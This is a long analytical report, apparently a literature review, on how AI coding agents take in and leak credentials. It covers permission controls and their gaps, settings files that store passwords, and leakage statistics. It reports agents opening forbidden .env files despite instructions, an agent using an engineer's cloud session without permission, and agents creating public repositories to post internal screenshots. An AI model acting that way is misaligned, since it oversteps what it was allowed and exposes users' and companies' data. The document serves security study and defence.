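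Claude Code's software enforces deny rules regardless of what the model tries to do. Without such a rule, Claude Code needs no approval to read files in the project, and according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, commands such as cat, which displays a file, also run without a prompt. A deny rule for .env blocks the built-in reading tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, including cat, but not a script that opens the file itself. To block such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what shell commands and the programs they start can reach. According to University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, the sandbox does not cover the built-in reading tool, although people commonly assume it restricts everything the agent reads.

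| Control in Claude Code | Built-in reading tool | The cat command | A script that opens the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |
| Deny rule alone | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Sandbox read restriction alone | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deny rule with sandbox on | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The last row works because Claude Code adds its deny rules to the sandbox's own restrictions. But the sandbox is off by default, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. It is also unavailable on native Windows, and if it cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. An administrator can configure Claude Code to stop the commands instead.

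Small errors in a deny rule can leave a file unprotected. A rule for .env applies to the current folder and everything below it, but not to the parent folder or to another project. Claude Code treats a path that begins with a single slash as relative to the project, although it looks absolute to most programmers. An absolute path needs two slashes. Even a correct rule covers only files, so if a program has already loaded a password into an environment variable, a command can print it without opening .env.

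Written instructions are the weakest of these controls. In two prompts, Roleke told the agents to protect secrets. One was a request for help with setup "without leaking any secrets", and Claude leaked more in response than it did when the setup prompt didn't mention secrets. In the other, Roleke requested a small feature and told the agents never to open .env or .yml configuration files, but some opened them anyway, apparently losing track of the instruction partway through the task. Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but according to Anthropic's documentation, instructions influence what a model attempts and don't change what the software permits.

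### When the task needs the credential

Intake can still be unrequested when a task requires a credential, although this is less clear because asking for the work could be seen as agreeing to share the credential. Suppose a developer asks an agent to update the structure of a database whose password is in .env. Only the program that connects to the database needs the password. That program can load .env itself, and only the result of the update has to reach the model. If the agent opens the file and reads the password, the intake is unrequested, because the developer agreed to the use of the password but made no decision about showing it to the model.

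A developer who asks the agent to look at the password in .env and find out why the program rejects its format has chosen to show the model that password, even though a tool reads the file, because the model has to see the password to do the task. A secret counts as given only if a person chose to let the model see it, and a task that requires a credential does not by itself imply that choice.

Approval prompts fall in between. Someone who approves a command to display .env has made a choice, at least if they read the prompt. Someone who approves a test run that happens to print a key has not. (Saving an approval can create a further copy of a secret, if the command itself contains one.)

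An agent can also use a credential without taking it in. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's Amazon cloud environment, so it used the engineer's existing session in Amazon's command-line program. This is an anecdote about a customer of HYPR, which sells a product for controlling agents, and it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. Amazon's program can supply the credentials itself, so the model may never have seen them. If so, the incident falls outside the definition of intake, even though the agent acted with the engineer's access, which nobody had given it. A credential broker, which keeps the key away from the model, would not prevent this unless it also restricted what the agent could request.

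## Where agents leave secrets behind

A coding agent writes files of its own while it works, including settings, transcripts of its sessions and notes for later ones. Some agents also take screenshots or post messages online. If a secret has reached the agent, the agent can copy it into any of these files, screenshots or messages without anyone having decided to put it there. The copy becomes public when somebody publishes the project or when the agent publishes what it made.

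A secret that an agent leaves behind has no function in the program and often sits in a hidden folder that developers seldom open. A hardcoded key, by contrast, is in the source code because the program needs it, and anyone who reviews the code might notice it. A developer who carefully keeps every key out of the code can still publish one that an agent left behind.

### From approval to publication

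The best-documented case involves Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" option. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks the agent to look something up in a test database. The agent finds the password in the project's configuration and proposes a command that starts with PGPASSWORD= and the password, followed by the database program and the server's address. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands, so the developer sees this one and permanently approves it.

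Claude Code then saves an allow rule, which lets matching commands run in later sessions without another approval prompt. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the rule can be a pattern that matches many commands, such as all those that begin with "npm test", or a single exact command. Claude Code stores an exact command word for word, so the password ends up in plain text in .claude/settings.local.json inside the project folder. If the command had referred to an environment variable such as $DB_URL, the rule would have contained only the variable's name.

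Anthropic intends this file to stay on the developer's machine. Anthropic's documentation explains that when Claude Code first writes the file in a Git repository that doesn't already ignore it, it adds the file to the user's global exclude list, which applies to every repository on that computer. It does not edit the project's own .gitignore, which travels with the project. This leaves several gaps:

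- Git applies ignore rules only to files it is not yet tracking. Once anyone has committed the settings file (saved it as part of the project's history), each new approval goes into the tracked copy without a warning.
- A folder may become a repository only after Claude Code has written the file. Nothing then excludes the file, unless Claude Code had already added the entry while working in another repository on the same computer.
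- The exclude list stays behind when the project moves to another computer. A fresh clone does not contain an ignored file, so this matters mainly when somebody copies the whole folder or has already committed the file.
- If a user creates the file by hand, the documentation tells them to exclude it themselves.

In any of these cases, a commit that includes every changed file also includes the settings file, and pushing it to a public repository publishes the password. The agent may well make that commit. Cornelißen notes that Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about .env and credentials.json but do not list Claude Code's own settings file. Deleting the file afterwards removes it only from the project's current version, because Git keeps the earlier versions, as does every fork and clone.

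### What Apiiro counted

In early November 2026, Apiiro, which sells software security products, published the results of a search of public GitHub repositories for this file. The search ran from November 1 to 3 and also covered older versions of the file, saved transcripts of agent sessions, and the shared settings file that teams commit on purpose.

| Where Apiiro looked | Files found | Where it found secrets | Distinct secrets |
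|---|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 1,122 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of the same file | – | 509 repositories | 734 more |
| Shared settings file | 76,011 | 298 files | – |
| All of these, plus transcripts and similar files | – | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Some news reports gave the number of files as the number of secrets. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) refers to "roughly 1,100 exposed secrets". The summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere. The first number should be 1,379, which brings the sum to Apiiro's total of 2,539.

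Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it matched a known provider's key format, or if it was a password or token beside the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), 636 of the 1,379 secrets qualified under the first rule and 743 under the second. The second rule makes this count better than most counts of exposed secrets, because it can detect a password like "sunshine" from the command around it. It also excludes passwords for databases that only the developer's own machine can reach, which would be of little use to a stranger.

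Many of the credentials would be powerful if they work. More than a third open a database directly, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Apiiro also found 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon keys. It identified 63 organisations among the credentials' owners. The most serious cases The Hacker News mentions include a database vendor's cloud key with administrator rights and a password that gives full control of a medical records database.

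Nobody knows how many of the secrets Apiiro found work. Apiiro did not test any of the credentials or connect to any of the servers, so its figures are counts of exposed secrets, live or not. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro does not say whether anyone misused the secrets. A figure from Truffle Security, relayed by Reed (2026) in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, is better evidence that files of this kind contain working keys. Truffle reports 2,655 working keys in the configuration files of AI coding tools since January 2025. That count covers several tools and almost two years, so dividing it by Apiiro's total would not give the share of Apiiro's secrets that are live.

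About 1.1% of the public copies contained a secret. This figure doesn't measure how likely a given Claude Code user is to have a secret in the file, because Apiiro could see only the copies that people had published despite the exclude list. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Each permanent approval adds a line, so a developer who has clicked the option for months has had many more chances to save a password.

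Every file with a secret was still public on its repository's default branch, the version that visitors see first. According to IT Post, half of the files had been there for at least 217 days, and 118 repositories had contained theirs for more than a year. Some of the secrets are probably newer than the files, since later approvals may have added them. The same secrets also appeared in 211 forks of 74 repositories.

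### Who committed the files

Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 repositories that contained a secret. In 539 of them (49%), at least one commit that changed the settings file listed Claude as a co-author. Apiiro infers that Claude itself often commits the file.

The figure supports that reading but doesn't prove it for any particular secret. The developer may have told the agent to commit everything in the folder. The secret may have been added in a different commit from the one that lists Claude.

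Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave a different account on the Hacker News forum on November 7. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the cases appeared when "the files were manually created and checked in". The documentation confirms that Claude Code's protection can miss a file made by hand. But manual creation is a poor explanation for most of the leak, because few people would type a long database command with its password into a list of permissions, whereas the "don't ask again" option adds such commands to the list. It is more believable that people committed the files manually. As Reed points out, Cherny's account and Apiiro's data concern different things, and neither establishes how each copy reached GitHub.

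Cherny also acknowledged that Claude Code had not removed secrets from what it saves, and said the team wanted to prototype basic secret scanning and the use of auto mode to catch sensitive commands. In auto mode, classifiers decide on routine permission requests instead of the user. Another commenter replied that auto mode can still save a sensitive command when it stops to ask the user, and Cherny called this a "good catch". Cherny gave no date for a fix, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced one by early December.

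Anthropic had received warnings well before this. According to TechSpot, someone filed a bug report in Claude Code's public repository in August 2025, and later reports described the settings file missing from ignore lists. Reed, citing Apiiro, writes that Anthropic answered none of four such reports and that three closed automatically. In February 2026, ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* warned that the folders of the coding assistants Claude Code, Cursor and Continue were accumulating secrets that developers then pushed to GitHub.

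### The same file in published packages

The settings file can also become public through npm, a public registry where JavaScript developers share code. The npm program builds each package from the contents of the project folder. This includes the .claude folder unless the developer either gives npm a list of files to include or excludes the folder, usually in a file called .npmignore. Claude Code's entry in the global Git ignore list doesn't help, because that list only affects what Git commits.

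Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a program that followed the registry's feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and looked for the file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained it, and 33 files in 30 packages held credentials. The credentials included npm tokens that allow the holder to publish packages, GitHub tokens, and an npm username, password and email address in one saved command. *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (Williams, 2026) reported the findings in April and credited them to researchers at Check Point, Lakera's parent company.

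| | Apiiro, GitHub | Lakera, npm |
|---|---|---|
| What it searched for | Copies of the file | Packages containing the file |
| Number found | 104,185 | 428 |
| Files with credentials | 1,122 | 33 |
| Approximate share | 1 in 93 | 1 in 13 |

The rate in npm packages is about seven times as high. Although 33 is a small number, a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Lakera counted plain-text test logins for local development accounts, which Apiiro would normally exclude because it required a public server. People who publish packages also run commands that need a publishing token, so their settings files may really contain more credentials. Lakera doesn't give enough detail to separate these explanations.

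The 30 packages are only about 1 in 1,550 of the 46,500 scanned. But even one stolen publishing token can do a lot of damage, because it lets a thief release a new version of a package that other people's programs install. The exposure is also hard to undo. Lakera warns that marking a version as deprecated doesn't delete it or affect cached copies.

Lakera's post does not report testing the credentials, although the bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* calls them "live credentials". Some very likely were live, since people rarely save a command that fails, but others may have expired after they were saved.

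### Screenshots in public repositories

In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* described agents that published internal material more directly. Glow found that agents used by developers at more than 300 organisations had posted over 13,000 internal images across more than 900 GitHub repositories.

Developers often ask coding agents to attach screenshots showing that a change to a user interface works. GitHub's image upload for code reviews works only in a web browser, while coding agents work from the command line, so some agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them. Glow reproduced this with Claude Code on a version of the game Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that GitHub could not display images from a private repository in the review, so it created a new public repository for two screenshots. In 93% of the real cases, the repository was under an employee's own username,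 where a company that audits only its own GitHub account would not look.

The workaround also spread between agents. At one software vendor, over a dozen agents saved it as a skill within a week and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for reviews.

This leak exposed company and customer information, but there is no good evidence that it exposed credentials. The images that Glow describes show a utility company's billing records, a financial firm's treasury console and unreleased product features. Glow writes in its one-line summary that agents were exposing "secrets", but neither its account of the findings nor Markovic's (2026) news report, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, identifies a single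 exposed key or password. A screenshot can contain a key, for example on a settings page, and a text-only scanner would miss it. Glow advises organisations to replace any legible credentials. The 13,000 images should not be counted as exposed secrets until somebody has checked them for credentials.

### Key patterns in agents' posts

Agents can also put secrets into messages. Moltbook is a social platform, opened in January 2026, where people can take part only through an AI agent that posts for them. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents from nine days of its public archive. Their scan flagged 25,376 "potential security issues", including 572 matches for API key patterns, one of which was for the format of an Anthropic key.

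A match shows only that text has the form of a key. Placeholders and revoked keys also have that form, and they are especially likely on Moltbook, where nearly 14% of posts dealt with security and attacks. Some matches may also be duplicates, since one group of accounts posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. In ChatGPT conversations, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could confirm a secret by hand in only 8% of pattern matches. At that rate, 46 of the 572 matches would contain a confirmable secret, although the two collections may differ.

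Zhang and colleagues call these matches "involuntary information leakage", but they attribute more than 8,000 of them, all from a single agent, to operators who use automated tools to extract credentials and instructions from other agents. A message that asks for a key, or describes what one looks like, can match a pattern without revealing anything. The study therefore shows that agents post text that resembles keys, but it does not provide a reliable count of the secrets agents left on the platform.

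### Who is responsible

A developer who clicks "don't ask again" has seen the command and approved it, and so in a limited sense agreed to everything that followed. But the developer can't tell from the label that Claude Code will keep the text of the command, and in Cornelißen's example the agent, not the developer, put the password in the command. A developer who publishes a commit without checking which files it contains is more clearly at fault, though this is the kind of work that people hand to agents.

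Anthropic had the most control over the settings file. It chose to store complete commands inside the project folder, which is apparently unusual, since Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code does this by default. Apiiro also reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so improving the model would not necessarily prevent it. Claude Code could instead keep approvals in a file in the user's home folder, where it already stores some information about each project, such as whether the user trusts it. Anthropic did take a reasonable precaution with the global exclude list, and editing every project's .gitignore would have meant changing a file that belongs to the whole team. These points are a much weaker defence after August 2025, when the first bug report described the problem.

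GitHub and npm published what their users sent them, and the passwords were already in the wrong place when they reached the platforms. The platforms are still a useful second safeguard. Both could refuse or flag files that are almost never meant to be public, and npm could leave the .claude folder out of packages by default. Scanning file contents would help less. A scanner that matches only providers' key formats could detect at most 636 of Apiiro's 1,379 secrets, and two popular scanners together missed 215 of the 1,122 files.

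Anthropic, which could have fixed the settings file problem once for all its users, bears most of the responsibility for it. Responsibility for the screenshots falls on both the makers of the agents and the employers who let the agents create public repositories without asking anyone. The developers had asked for images that reviewers could see, and the agents made them visible to everyone, though no fixed rule in the software required it. Whoever is to blame, only the owner of a leaked credential or the service that issued it can revoke it, and neither can do so until someone notices the leak.

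## Secrets in code repositories and the effect of AI assistance

Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in the files that Claude Code leaves behind, far fewer than developers publish in ordinary code. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub repositories in 2025. The same annual report is the source of a widely repeated claim that AI assistance doubles the rate at which code leaks secrets.

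### How repository studies count

The number of secrets a study finds depends heavily on which versions of the code it scans. A scan of the current default branch misses keys that a developer deleted years ago, which a scan of the full Git history would find. Researchers also have to decide whether to count a key that appears in 50 files once or 50 times, and whether to check with the issuing service that the key still works.

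Meli and colleagues made the first large academic count of secrets on GitHub. From October 31, 2017 to April 20, 2018, they queried GitHub's search engine every half hour for terms such as "api_key" and downloaded the matching files. They also searched a snapshot of 3.4 million openly licensed repositories. They looked for 15 types of API key and four types of private key, then discarded any match that had unusual entropy for its type, contained a common English word or included a sequence such as "ABCD".

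This left 575,456 occurrences of 201,642 distinct secrets. The most common 0.1% of RSA private keys made up nearly half of all RSA key occurrences, probably because many projects include the same test keys. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try any key, so they could not tell how many were live. They examined the context around 240 candidates by hand and estimated from these that 89% of the secrets were sensitive.

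For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), Truffle Security scanned the default branches of 224 million public repositories that had been collected for training AI models. In July 2026, the company tested each possible credential against the service it appeared to belong to.

| Source | Code searched | Copies | Keys tested | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meli and colleagues | Six months of new files, plus a snapshot | Counted once | No | 201,642 |
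| GitGuardian | New public commits in 2025 | Rule not spelled out | Not for the total | 28.65 million |
| Truffle Security | Default branches in August 2025 | Counted once | Yes | 543,699 |

GitGuardian's number for one year is about 53 times Truffle Security's number for all years. The two don't conflict, because GitGuardian includes secrets that developers later deleted or revoked, and 44.6% of its total consists of "generic" secrets, such as passwords, which it usually can't test. GitGuardian uses a machine-learning filter to remove strings that are probably harmless. Kenney and colleagues described the total in the previous edition of GitGuardian's report as a vendor measurement rather than a census, and the same caution applies to this edition.

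These counts exclude private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Internal repositories may simply be larger, but developers are also likely to take less care with code they don't expect strangers to read.

### Keys for AI services and MCP files

GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They include 113,000 keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. A leaked key of this kind shows that a program calls a model, but not that a model wrote the program. Secrets for AI services were only 4.5% of all the secrets found in 2025 and about 8% of the increase in that total from 2024. Part of the 81% rise may be due to GitGuardian getting better at recognizing these secrets, since it added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, and can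 now name the provider for some keys it would once have classed as generic.

MCP configuration files contained 24,008 distinct secrets, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian tested them. The true share of live secrets could be higher, because many types of credential can't be tested automatically. Developers put keys in these files partly because they follow setup instructions. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides show an API key typed into the configuration or passed on the command line, and that examples for the Postgres database include a full address with the username and password.

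Secrets end up in MCP files because most MCP servers need a credential and few offer an alternative to a fixed one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve access through a login page instead of pasting a key into a file. Even so, MCP files accounted for fewer than one in 1,000 of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025.

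### Credentials that only appear on the finished website

A website can leak keys even when its code repository contains none. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched recordings of about 10 million websites from September 2025, including the scripts and other files that each landing page loaded in a browser. A scanner flagged about 2 million candidate credentials for 14 services. The researchers tested them with harmless requests that required a login and found that only 1,748 of the credentials worked.

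Most of the false matches came from GitHub's old token format, which has no prefix. Excluding GitHub and the network company Cloudflare, which had a similar problem, about 21% of the candidates worked. Many of the remaining candidates were probably real keys that their owners had already replaced.

About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript files, and 62% of those were in bundles, which a build tool creates by combining many scripts into one. Build tools can copy the value of an environment variable into a bundle, so a developer who keeps a key out of the source code, as usually advised, may still send it to every visitor. A scan of the repository would not find the key.

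The damage from one key can be large. The 119 working GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Another credential gave root access to several cloud services of a bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Demir and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they tested credentials for only 14 services, while the scanner detected 557 credential types. They did not compare AI-written code with other code, so their results can't confirm or refute the claim about doubling.

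### More secrets, but fewer per commit

Leaked secrets on GitHub rose 34% in one year, but GitHub grew about as fast, so the rise alone does not show that programmers or their tools have become more likely to leak secrets. The figures below come from GitGuardian, with the 2024 values for secrets and commits calculated from the reported growth.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
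| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33% |
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
| Secrets per developer | 1.25 | 1.26 | +1% |
| Commits per developer | 80 | 85 | +7% |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |

The average developer leaked about as many secrets as the year before but made slightly more commits, so secrets per commit fell. Part of that fall may be due to push protection, a GitHub feature that blocks uploads containing a recognised key. Truffle Security estimates that it roughly halves the rate at which such keys reach public code.

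The size of the increase also depends on the 2024 base. The previous edition of the report gave 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, as Kenney and colleagues record, and the increase from that number is only 21%. The 34% figure implies a base of about 21.4 million, and SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) likewise gives about 21 million. The base is probably lower because GitGuardian strengthened its filter for false positives and re-scanned public code back to 2021. If so, 34% is the fairer figure, because the 21% compares a strictly filtered year with a loosely filtered one. The new filter would also have removed about a tenth of the 2024 total, which is more than the 6% fall in secrets per commit.

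Coding assistants could have increased these totals without making a typical commit any riskier, by bringing millions of new people to GitHub or helping existing developers produce more. The claim that AI assistance doubles leakage, however, is about the risk per commit.

### The claim that AI assistance doubles leakage

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the difference as causal, claiming that AI tools "doubled the rate" of leaks. An AI system generated that summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. GitGuardian warns in a blog post against reading the difference as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

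To get from the two percentages to the causal claim, one has to accept all of the following:

1. Commits that name Claude as co-author leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%.
2. Commits written without AI leaked them at a rate of 1.5%.
3. The co-author tag reliably separates AI-assisted commits from the rest.
4. Apart from the assistant, the two groups are alike in their size, authors and projects.
5. The result for Claude Code in 2025 also holds for other assistants and later versions.

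#### What the two percentages measure

The 1.5% figure is an average over all public commits, including those by Claude Code and other assistants. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%, so the figure seems to be the number of secrets per 100 commits. GitGuardian describes it as the share of commits that contain a credential. The two measures would be equal only if every leaking commit contained exactly one secret, but a single commit can contain several.

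Claude Code barely affects the average because it co-authored only 0.4% of the commits. Excluding those commits, which account for 0.9% of the leaks, lowers the baseline from 1.48% to 1.47%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining commits contain code from other assistants, or from Claude without a tag.

The 3.2% yearly average is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, in which Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month, and this one should be well below it, because the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 by December, which accounted for 2.16 million of the year's roughly 7.8 million Claude Code commits. Even if every earlier commit had leaked at the August rate, the yearly average would be about 2.6%, or 1.8 times the baseline. But a tool with 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaks has a little over twice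 the average rate, which supports the 3.2%. GitGuardian probably used different counting rules for the yearly and monthly figures, but it does not explain the difference.

#### Commit size

From April 2025 onward, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as the baseline. A commit with twice as much code has about twice as many places for a key, so size alone could explain most of the gap in leak rates. In August, Claude Code's rate was 2.4 times the human rate. Adjusting for a twofold difference in length would leave an excess of about 20% per line.

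Other research also finds that agents make larger commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares a small sample of 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 human commits from the same projects. The median commit added 52 lines for the agent and 28 for people. *Agent or Human?* (2026), which compares commits from the same repositories and period, reports more changed lines per file for Claude Code and Copilot than for people, but no clear difference for Cursor.

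Whether to adjust for size depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a developer needs 1,000 lines of code either way and the agent writes them in fewer, larger commits, the rate per commit is misleading and the rate per line should be used. If the agent leads the developer to publish 2,000 lines instead of 1,000, the additional leaks result from using it, and adjusting for size would hide them.

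#### New programmers and project types

Beginners may rely more on AI and also know less about handling keys. GitGuardian cites GitHub's figure that 80% of its new developers use the Copilot assistant in their first week. If beginners leak more secrets, some of the gap could be due to their inexperience rather than to the assistants.

The best available evidence suggests that developers' experience is only weakly related to leaks. Meli and colleagues compared 180,101 contributors to repositories with leaks against 360,074 contributors to randomly chosen repositories, using GitHub activity as a measure of experience, and found only small differences. But they could not identify who had committed each secret, so they included everyone who had contributed to a leaking repository. Their data also predate AI assistants by years. Early users of Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, may have been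 more experienced than average, in which case adjusting for experience would widen the gap.

The type of project is probably more important. A program that takes payments or calls a language model needs at least one key, while a commit that corrects a spelling mistake in a manual can hardly leak anything. The 1.94 billion commits in the baseline include a great many like that correction. If people use Claude Code mostly to build new applications that connect to online services, its commits would leak secrets more often even if the agent handled keys exactly as a person does. GitGuardian's published comparison does not adjust for project type.

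#### The co-author tag

GitGuardian identified Claude Code's commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Users can remove the line, and it is missing if they copy code from the agent and commit it themselves. Claude-assisted commits without the line are counted in the baseline, which makes the two groups more alike and would hide part of any real effect.

*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) counts several kinds of declarations of AI use in 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages. Only 2.93% of commits in the year to July 29, 2026 included one, although the monthly share rose from 0.48% to 5.32%. Many more commits likely involved AI.

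Tagged commits may also be unrepresentative. They come disproportionately from sessions in which the agent made the commit as well as writing the code, and developers who delegate the commit may check its contents less carefully. The tag would then partly reflect how people work, and a fair comparison would be with human developers who commit everything in a folder without looking.

#### The gap closed by December

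Claude Code's leak rate peaked in July and August, then fell to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits in December, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the decline to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that the model or the workflow around it had improved. The timing fits only loosely, because the rate was apparently already falling when the model came out.

Commit sizes changed over the same months. GitGuardian writes in one place that the lengths of human and AI-assisted commits had evened out by the end of the year, which would fit the idea that size had caused the gap. Elsewhere it writes that Claude Code's commits remained consistently larger. If that is correct, Claude Code was leaking fewer secrets per line than people were by December. The population of users also changed beyond recognition, from 22 co-authored commits in January to more than 2 million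 in December. (With 22 commits, a single leaked key gives a rate of 45 per 1,000, so the earliest months mean very little.)

Claude Code's commits probably leaked secrets more often than average in mid-2025, but the evidence does not show that the assistant was the reason. Commit size and project type could plausibly account for most or all of the difference. "Twice as likely" has even less support as a description of AI coding tools at the end of 2026, because the figures behind it cover one tool in one year, and the gap had disappeared before that year ended.

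### Models that write keys into code

An assistant could plausibly cause leaks by leading developers to put keys in source code. When asked for code that calls an online service, a model may write a line that assigns the key directly, with a placeholder such as "your-api-key". The developer replaces the placeholder with a live key, the program works, and the key goes into the next commit. If the model had written code that reads the key from an environment variable, the developer would have had to store it somewhere else.

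In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) asked popular models for two short Python programs, one that posts a message to Slack and one that charges a dollar through Stripe. Most of the models recommended hardcoding the key, though the newest did best. At the time, Slack's documentation recommended environment variables, but Stripe's own example hardcoded the key, so the models weren't always departing from official advice.

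Leon also found that, in the code editor VS Code, GPT-4o used an environment variable when editing a file but hardcoded the key in the chat window. A filter recognised the hardcoded credential, but VS Code showed only a small note that read "1 vulnerability". Two prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows that the software around a model affects the result.

Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), hardcoded credentials made up 7.2% of the weaknesses found in Python code and 27.8% of those in Java. These percentages are shares of weaknesses, so they don't show what proportion of programs contained a hardcoded credential. The credentials often appeared in code that connects to a database, and one published example came from GPT-4.1.

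*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) tested 27 models and coding tools, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 730 requests that never mentioned security. The tests produced 135 configurations for Jenkins, a system that automatically builds and releases software and usually needs powerful credentials. Of these, 106 (78.5%) were vulnerable, and Flood lists hardcoded credentials first among the recurring faults. The 78.5% also includes missing access controls and other problems, and the 135 configurations appear to come from only five requests, each given to all 27 systems. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, so the results may not describe what developers use now.

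All of these tests measure what models write when nobody corrects them. They show that assistants can hardcode keys, but not whether they do so more often than people, because no human programmers were given the same tasks. People hardcode keys too, and the models presumably learned it from them. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, which is some evidence that agents are not careless in general. But a leaked key doesn't stop a program from working, so developers may have no reason to revert the commit that contains it.

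### A study that could establish the cause

Researchers could learn much more from public data than the current comparison shows. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed code immediately before and after each AI-authored commit in more than 6,000 repositories to separate the problems a commit introduced from those already there. The same method with a secret scanner would show which commits added a key. A good comparison would match AI-assisted and human commits by the same developer, in the same repository and the same months, and report secrets per commit and per added line. Older human commits would be a poor substitute because people's habits may have changed since assistants became common.

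Untagged AI commits are a harder problem, but a program could find some of those in the baseline by their style. *Agent or Human?* reports that a typical commit message by Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories.

Even a careful comparison of this kind would not fully settle the question, because developers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give it the work of connecting to outside services and do the rest themselves, its commits will contain more keys for that reason alone. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving programmers a series of realistic tasks, each requiring a traceable credential issued for the experiment, and randomly deciding whether an agent may help with each task. The programmers should not know that the study is about secrets. The main outcome would be the number of credentials pushed per completed task, including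 any that push protection blocked, since a blocked push is still a mistake.

Such an experiment need not be enormous. Detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3% of commits, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.015)² ≈ 1,530

commits in each group. The real number would be higher because one person's commits resemble each other, but tasks that always involve a credential should produce more leaks and so reduce it again. A large company could run a similar study on its own code by giving teams access to an agent in random order and scanning everything they push. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a November survey of the risks of building software by describing it to a model, still lists the lack of benchmarks for leakage under realistic development conditions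 as a gap in the research.

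## How secrets end up in a model's weights

A developer who publishes a key on GitHub or in a web page may also be giving it to companies that train language models, because those companies collect public code and web pages in bulk. Whether a model memorizes the key depends largely on how often the key appears in the training data and whether the model has to predict it during training.

### Memorizing a key and learning what keys look like

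According to Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, a model has memorized a training string when it gives that string an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights contain information about it. Memorization is exact if the model can reproduce every character, and approximate if its output differs slightly from the original. A common test for approximate memorization, described in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), counts the edits needed to turn the output into the training text, divides that number by the length and accepts any result below a chosen threshold.

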